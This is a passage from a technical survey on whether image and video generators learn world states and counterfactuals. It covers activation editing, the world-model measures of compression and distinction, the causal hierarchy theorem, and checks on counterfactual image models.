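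Brodjian and colleagues ran a crude version in Rayworld. They gave the network the complete history of the changed world, then copied all of its latest activations at one layer into the original run. The Edit Index was +0.41 after block 1 and +0.89 after block 5. Suitable activations therefore exist, and they work much better than those the inverse map calculates. But copying all the activations doesn't show which of them represent the disc. Copying at the last layer must also work, because only the output layer follows it.

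Learning the map creates a different problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, one can match almost any network with almost any algorithm for the same task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer can be set to produce any possible answer. Because the activations then identify the input, a flexible enough map can itself calculate the algorithm's variable and send each swapped combination to activations that give the required answer.

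The team also saw this in practice, using sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and language models had to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, the swap test gave perfect scores for networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps did fail on names that were absent from their training, so testing on new cases offers some protection. Scores from linear maps followed the network's real ability more closely, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues found no principled reason to require such maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no large pretrained language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly. That makes linear maps a sensible default but doesn't rule out exceptions.

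Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, but swapping the gender through this map still changed the verb as intended. The map had joined a direction in the activations that distinguished men from women to another that influenced the verb. A similar map appeared to locate where Llama 3.1 8B represents the carry in addition, but deleting the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need those dimensions, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

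An image generator could give the same false result. One direction in its internal state might distinguish low lamps from high ones, and another might lengthen shadows. A trained map could link the two even if the generator never does. This is less likely with Brodjian and colleagues' editors, which are never trained on whether an edit succeeds.

### Equal states and equal futures

Another family of tests uses neither maps nor edits. In a simulator, two histories that lead to the same state must have the same possible futures. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into two measures. *Compression* tests whether a network accepts the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. *Distinction* tests whether, for two histories that end in different states, it correctly identifies which continuations are possible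 after one but not the other.

They use a version of Connect Four to show why checking only the next move is not enough. The board has 1,000 rows, and players drop discs into its seven columns until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

The main experiment trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns, without a map. In the table, "distinction" means recall, the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network gets right.

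| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Location decoded | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Compression is a strict measure, since one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations means failure for that pair of histories. But the low scores mattered in practice. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes went from producing valid routes 99% of the time to 8%. The network trained on random routes was almost unaffected.

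The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on games with random legal moves scored 0.98 for compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The networks that Brodjian and colleagues edited had also trained on random games, so their success with standard Othello may depend on varied training data as well as on the rules. Videos of ordinary life are probably more like championship games, since people rarely film unusual actions such as stacking plates on an egg.

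In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether networks use the state when they learn something new. They trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another and never matched Newton's law. They also trained Othello networks further to output the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. They conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

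These results are consistent with the successful Othello edits. Further training changes a network's weights, and a network may use its internal board to choose moves without relying on it for a new task. But the results mean a state that works for one purpose may not be available for others, as Joseph and colleagues also found with motion and plausibility in V-JEPA 2.

### What a test on a large generator would need

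An equivalent test on an image or video generator requires open weights and a simulator that can re-run a scene with one variable changed. The lamp's angle from the shadow example would be a good variable because much of the picture depends on it. Researchers would render many rooms with known lamp angles, add noise to the pictures, pass them through the generator and record the activations. They would fit the three editors only on these pairs of angles and activations. Then they would change the represented angle while the generator draws a new room, and compare the result with the simulator's rendering of that room at the new angle. Scores for the affected pixels and for the whole picture would show whether the edit moved the shadows and left the furniture unchanged.

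Diffusion models complicate this design. They compute new activations at every denoising step, so later steps may undo a single edit and restore the old lamp. Researchers would have to fit and test editors at several noise levels. Video models that generate all frames together also have no latest state to overwrite. A generator can draw many acceptable rooms from the same prompt, so the test should either supply most of the scene as input or compare many samples with many simulations.

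The controls from Rayworld would matter even more. Copying activations from a run on the room with the lowered lamp would show how good an edit could be. Training a separate network to draw the room directly from the lamp's angle would show how much of the inverse map's success comes from the map itself. Probing the VAE latent and a generator with random weights would show what training added.

The tests of equal states could also be run on closed models that accept a video clip as input. If two clips show a ball reaching the same point at the same speed after different bounces, the generator's continuations should be alike. If two clips end with the same frame but the ball is moving at different speeds, the continuations should differ. Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed their measures for worlds with a finite number of states, so researchers testing video models would have to replace the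 lists of legal moves with a distance between sets of sampled clips.

In their review of related work, Brodjian and colleagues describe no test of this kind on a large image or video generator. The closest work they cite is Liu and Chen (2026), who edited learned world models and compared the resulting sequences with a simulator's counterfactuals, but needed counterfactual sequences to train both the models and the edits. Chen and colleagues edited depth in a large generator, Stable Diffusion, but compared the picture with the depth map they had asked for, not with a re-rendered scene. Kneifl and colleagues already have most of the tools for such a test. They could set the ball's speed to a chosen value in Wan 2.1's activations and compare its whole path with the simulator's, instead of checking only whether it rolls left or right.

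## Why fitting the data does not fix the counterfactuals

A generator can fit its training videos perfectly and still get counterfactuals about individual cases wrong. Mathematically, two models can agree on everything anyone has observed, and on the result of every possible experiment, yet disagree about what would have happened in a given case.

### Two worlds and one coin

Suppose a machine has a lever that can be set to 0 or 1 and a screen that shows heads (1) or tails (0). Each time it is used, the machine tosses a hidden fair coin U. Let Y(0) and Y(1) be what the screen would show with the lever at 0 and at 1. In the first world, the screen always shows the coin, so Y(0) = Y(1) = U. In the second, setting the lever to 1 reverses the display, so Y(0) = U and Y(1) = 1 − U.

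| Hidden coin | First world, lever at 0 | First world, lever at 1 | Second world, lever at 0 | Second world, lever at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Tails | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads |

In both worlds, each lever position gives heads half the time, however long we watch the machine or however many times we set the lever at random. Suppose the lever was at 0 and the screen showed heads. If the lever had been at 1 for that toss, the screen would certainly have shown heads in the first world and tails in the second. We would need both results for the same toss to find out which world this is, but each toss gives only one.

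Clips of the machine from the two worlds have the same statistics, so training on either set would produce the same video generator, apart from chance. Whatever that generator predicted for the other lever position would be wrong in at least one world, even with a larger network or more clips.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical version with two models. In one, a treatment affects nobody, while in the other it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Under either model, a clinical trial would find that half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. But if a treated patient has died, the first model implies that they would have died anyway, and the second that they would have lived without the treatment. The trial can't settle which is right because, as Pearl explains in *Theoretical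 Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can repeat the experiment on the same people without the drug.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that experiments generally leave some counterfactuals undetermined. For a given structural causal model M, the third level (counterfactuals) "collapses" into the second (interventions) if every model that has the same observed variables as M and gives the same answers about interventions also gives the same answers about counterfactuals. Experiments would then settle every counterfactual.

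The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost every model, no level is fully determined by the levels below it. "Almost every" means the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. The theorem assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

The proof for the top two levels generalises the coin example. It takes two settings of the hidden variables that lead to different results and swaps those results with a small probability. The swap is designed to leave every experiment's statistics unchanged while altering some combination of "what if" answers. Between the bottom two levels there are no exceptions, because some other model always fits the same observations but predicts different effects of an intervention.

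*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that observed images almost never determine the counterfactual ones. Knowing which variables cause which does not solve this problem, and neither does learning a correct representation of those variables. The problem is therefore separate from the impossibility of finding disentangled axes without labels.

The theorem implies that some counterfactual questions are open, but not necessarily all of them. Its exceptions have measure zero, but the physical world could still be one of them, because its laws are unusually regular and it is not a model drawn at random.

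### Relabelling the noise

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) applies the argument to networks that predict the results of actions. Its main example is a boat steered on a chosen heading while a hidden current pushes it. The counterfactual question is where the boat would have gone on another heading in the same current. The paper proves that training on what happened is not enough alone to determine this, whatever the amount of data or the size of the network.

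A generative model might seem to have a way round this. It turns random noise n into an outcome y = T_a(n) for action a, so we could recover the noise from the observed outcome and reuse it for another action a′:

y′ = T_a′(T_a⁻¹(y)).

But the data fix only how often each outcome occurs under each action. Let G_a be any rearrangement of the noise that leaves its distribution the same, such as reversing the sign of a normal variable, and replace T_a with T_a ∘ G_a. Every outcome is as frequent as before, but the counterfactual becomes

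y′ = T_a′(G_a′(G_a⁻¹(T_a⁻¹(y)))).

The two G terms cancel if the rearrangement is the same for both actions. If it differs, the answer can change, and the training data doesn't rule that out.

For example, a player aims a ball at a mark 1 m away, and the wind shifts it by w, where w and −w are equally likely. Suppose it lands at 1.3 m, so w = 0.3. If the player had aimed at the 2 m mark instead, the ball might have landed at 2 + w = 2.3 m. But if the path to that mark goes around a building where the same wind blows the other way, it would have landed at 2 − w = 1.7 m. The landing places for each mark have the same distribution in both cases.

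This matters because people often keep a diffusion model's starting noise and change the prompt. The second picture doesn't necessarily show what would have happened in the first scene. With a deterministic sampler and perfect training, the path from noise to picture depends only on the distribution of pictures for that prompt. For a single number such as the landing place, these paths can't cross, so the sampler preserves order, an assumption the data don't supply. A ball that went further than usual towards one mark therefore goes further than usual towards the other. The model would give 2.3 m in both cases, which would be wrong round the building.

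### What restores the answer

Some further assumption can make the counterfactual recoverable. *Counterfactual World Models* lists the main ones.

| What is known besides the outcomes | What can be recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | Average effects of actions, if the data cover those actions and nothing hidden influenced both the choice and the result; no individual counterfactuals |
| The hidden disturbance adds the same amount under every action | The exact counterfactual |
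| The outcome is one number that always rises with the disturbance | The exact counterfactual, by keeping the case's rank |
| Action and disturbance are separate, smoothly acting forces | A close approximation over short times |
| Paired outcomes, or a simulator | The counterfactual itself |

The second row leads to a simple rule. If μ(z, a) is the network's prediction from state z under action a, and z_next is what actually followed, then

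z_next(a′) = z_next + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a).

For the ball, this gives 1.3 + 2 − 1 = 2.3 m. The shadow calculation at the start carried over the 2 cm under the same assumption.

Few physical systems are exactly additive. But if the action and the disturbance push separately, each can alter the other's effect only through the movement it has already caused. Over a short time h, the rule's squared error, relative to the variation the disturbance causes, therefore shrinks in proportion to h². On four simulated systems, the same networks' predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactuals without the rule and 86–96% with it. Predictions for an underwater vehicle reached 90–94% but needed sixteen times as much data.

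When the assumption fails, using the rule can be worse than ignoring the outcome. Around the building, the rule misses by 0.6 m, whereas answering 2 m regardless of the outcome would miss by 0.3 m, so the rule's squared error is four times as large. The paper found failures where a disturbance scales the action, as a worn motor does, and at sudden contacts. Dominoes, pegs and colliding balls all involve contacts, so the rule is least reliable in many of the scenes that simulator benchmarks use.

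Some uses of counterfactuals don't require getting each one right. *Look Back* (2026) uses them to estimate how changing a program's choices would affect its average reward. Every causal model that fits the data gives a correct estimate on average, and the choice of model affects only how much the estimates vary. The choice matters more for a question about a single case, such as how a particular glass would have fallen, because models that fit the data can give different answers.

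### Building the causal graph in

Researchers who want counterfactual images often supply the structure themselves. Pawlowski and colleagues introduced the standard design in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020). A person draws a graph of causes, and neural networks then learn the equation for each variable.

Consider images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are also brighter, because the researchers generated them that way. The graph has arrows from thickness to brightness and from both to the image. To find out how a particular thin, dim 3 would have looked with thick strokes, the model takes Pearl's three steps:

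1. *Abduction* recovers the hidden noise. One network works out how bright this digit is compared with others of the same thickness, and another works out the features of the handwriting that thickness and brightness leave open.
2. *Action* sets the thickness to its new value.
3. *Prediction* calculates the new brightness from the new thickness and the old noise, then draws the image.

Setting the brightness instead does not change the thickness, because the graph has no arrow from brightness to thickness. An age axis and a grey-hair axis lack this asymmetry, but here the person who drew the graph supplied it.

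Abduction is the difficult step. For simple variables, Pawlowski and colleagues used normalising flows, which are exactly reversible networks. For images, they trained a second network to estimate the noise. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) notes that this design assumes there are no hidden common causes. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers had applied the design to graphs of five variables, and larger graphs were an open problem.

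Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use a diffusion model to draw the image. Their "spatial" abduction runs the deterministic sampler backwards from the picture x, given its causes pa, to find the starting noise u. Generating forwards from u with changed causes gives the counterfactual. But u mostly stores low-level layout, and a face can drift into someone else's as the sampler removes the noise. *Semantic abduction* adds a network that summarises the picture in a vector z, which stays fixed throughout:

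z = e(x), u = h⁻¹(x; z, pa), x′ = h(u; z, pa′).

Here e is the added network, h is the sampler and pa′ denotes the changed causes. A factor ω amplifies the effect of the changed causes at each step, because such inputs otherwise tend to have little effect on a diffusion model's output.

For photographs of faces, their graph has an arrow from smiling to an open mouth and treats glasses as a separate cause of the image. In early trials, changing a smile sometimes removed the person's hair or glasses, because the graph left out some associations in the photographs and the model had learned them as part of the smile. The researchers then added four attributes, including baldness and hats, as further causes and held them fixed.

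In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, Komanduri and Wu (2026) use the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to propose the causes and work out the consequences of a change, instead of drawing a graph by hand. Stable Diffusion XL then generates the resulting image, so the causal knowledge still comes from outside the image generator.

### Three checks on a counterfactual image

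Real photographs rarely come with their true counterfactuals. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) therefore checks properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. Let f(x, pa, pa′) be the picture a model returns for picture x when the causes of x change from pa to pa′, and let d measure the difference between two pictures or values.

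- *Composition*: changing nothing should leave the picture alone, so d(x, f(x, pa, pa)) should be zero.
- *Effectiveness*: a change should take hold. If a classifier C reads the causes from a picture, C(f(x, pa, pa′)) should equal pa′.
- *Reversibility*: changing a cause and changing it back should restore the picture, so d(x, f(f(x, pa, pa′), pa′, pa)) should be zero. This applies only if the picture and its causes determine the hidden noise.

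Monteiro and colleagues tested several models on coloured handwritten digits. These are the results for changing the digit.

| Model | Composition error | Correct digit after the change | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the picture unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Draws a new picture, ignoring the original | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

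In the first row, a useless model gets perfect scores on two of the checks, so no single check is enough. Repeating a check also reveals errors that are hard to see after one pass. After ten rounds that were supposed to change nothing, the VAE's composition error had risen to 17.36, almost as high as that of a model that ignores the original.

Rasal and colleagues report the same three measures for their diffusion models on uncoloured digits. The errors are on a different scale from those above.

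| Model | Composition error | Correct digit after the change | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSCM, an earlier diffusion model | 0.41 | 17.0% | 1.31 |
| Spatial abduction, ω = 1.5 | 0.62 | 99.6% | 2.56 |
| Semantic abduction, ω = 1.5 | 0.34 | 97.5% | 2.53 |
| Semantic abduction, ω = 3 | 1.20 | 99.9% | 3.17 |

DiffSCM preserves the picture well mainly because it hardly ever changes the digit. At the same ω, semantic abduction preserves more of the picture than spatial abduction but produces slightly fewer correct digits. Raising ω produces more correct digits but preserves less of the picture.

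These checks can reject a bad model, but they can't identify the right one. Suppose a picture shows both the lever and the screen of the coin machine. One model moves the lever and keeps the result on the screen, and the other moves the lever and reverses the result. Both leave the picture alone when nothing changes, put the lever where it should be, and restore the original when the lever goes back, so both get perfect scores even though they give opposite results. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, which tests whether the order of several changes matters, but both models would pass that too.

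The graph doesn't distinguish the two worlds either, since both are consistent with an arrow from the lever to the screen. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that several values of z may fit a picture equally well and lead to different counterfactuals.

### Experiments that nobody planned

One reply is that video contains many accidental experiments, such as someone flipping a light switch, a cat knocking over a vase, or a gust slamming a door. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that internet video implicitly records the causal order of events, and that anything that happens outside a local scene acts on it as an intervention.

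Monteiro and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits suggest how much a few such cases can help. When each digit nearly always had its own colour, changing the digit with a VAE produced a hue error of 10.7% of the hue range, compared with 1.3% when colours were random. They then gave 1% of the training digits random colours and resampled the data so that every combination was equally common, which reduced the error to 2.3%. Without resampling, the error was 8.5%, or 2.7% with a different training setting. Rare exceptions can therefore help a model separate two attributes, but how much it learns from them depends on the training.

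The resampling relied on labels for digit and colour. Video has no labels for which changes came from outside, and people act for reasons. For example, they switch on lamps when a room is dark, so lit lamps in videos appear with dark windows.

Even perfect experiments reach only Pearl's second level, intervention. Video can go further when a hidden condition stays the same. If the coin inside the machine kept its value while someone moved the lever, a single clip would show both results and reveal which world produced it. Gusts of wind and unlucky bounces do not persist, but friction, mass and the slope of a table often do, so two balls rolling across the same table come close to paired data.

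### How much is hidden

Another reply is that everyday physics is nearly deterministic. The causal hierarchy theorem allows an exception for deterministic models. These models have no hidden noise to relabel, so interventions determine all their counterfactuals, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives them as a simple case of this.

This works well for light. Shadows depend almost entirely on the shape of the room, the materials in it and the position of the lamp, so a generator that has these needs little else. It works less well for motion, because anything the model can't observe counts as noise, even if physics determines it completely. The current under the boat obeys the laws of fluids, but the camera doesn't show it. A single frame doesn't show mass or friction either.

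Determinism also closes only the upper gap. A deterministic model still has to predict interventions correctly, and observations alone don't guarantee that.

### Agents that adapt

A theorem from Google DeepMind seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They measure adaptation by regret δ, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls below that of the best possible policy. The changes are local interventions, such as lowering every lamp by 20 degrees, and mixtures of them. The agent is told what the change is but cannot retrain.

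If the agent is optimal after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the reward. If its regret is small, its decisions give an approximate model whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Both results hold for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the environment but the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment.

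The proof uses the point at which an agent switches its guess. Suppose an agent is rewarded for correctly guessing whether a shadow touches a cup. Someone lowers the lamp in a fraction q of the rooms and blocks the shadow in the rest. If lowering the lamp makes the shadow reach the cup with probability P, an optimal agent guesses "touches" when qP is above one half. If the agent switches to that guess at q = 0.625, then P = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An outsider who knows q can therefore learn the effect of lowering the lamp from the agent's guesses. The full proof repeats this with many mixtures of interventions.

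The theorem counts prediction as a decision task, so it doesn't exclude generators on that ground. But it assumes an agent that already copes with every local change, and training on a fixed collection of videos doesn't guarantee this. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a passive generator learns causes. Richens and Everitt state that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. Current generators are also far from meeting the theorem's condition, as their low scores in PhyCoVE show. Generators trained on varied actions, such as those that simulate robots, are better candidates.

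Even if a generator met the condition, that would not show it had learned counterfactual structure, because the causal model in the theorem covers only interventions. The two coin machines have identical intervention probabilities, so an agent could adapt perfectly to every change in either machine without any information about which one it was dealing with. The theorem also concerns what an outsider could work out from the agent's behaviour, and does not establish that the network stores a state that researchers could edit, as they can in Othello-GPT.

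### What this means for pretraining

These results don't rule out a pretrained generator getting counterfactuals right, but fitting the videos can't be the whole reason if it does. The generator must also depend on an assumption that happens to be true. That assumption may come from the data (clips in which hidden conditions persist), the architecture (a sampler that preserves order) or the training (paired runs of a simulator), and developers may not have chosen it deliberately.

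Validation loss, the usual measure of progress, therefore can't show whether a generator has the right assumption. Two generators with equal loss may produce different counterfactuals in every individual case. Distinguishing them requires paired outcomes, either from a simulator or from scenes where the hidden conditions stay the same, such as Küchler and colleagues' rooms with the lamp on and off.

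Non-identification does not explain every counterfactual error. The toy car in PhyCoVE should have sunk without its float, whatever the hidden details of the water, but the generator left it floating. That was a mistake about an ordinary intervention, and more varied training data could correct it. Non-identification concerns finer questions, such as which way this particular car would have tipped as it sank.
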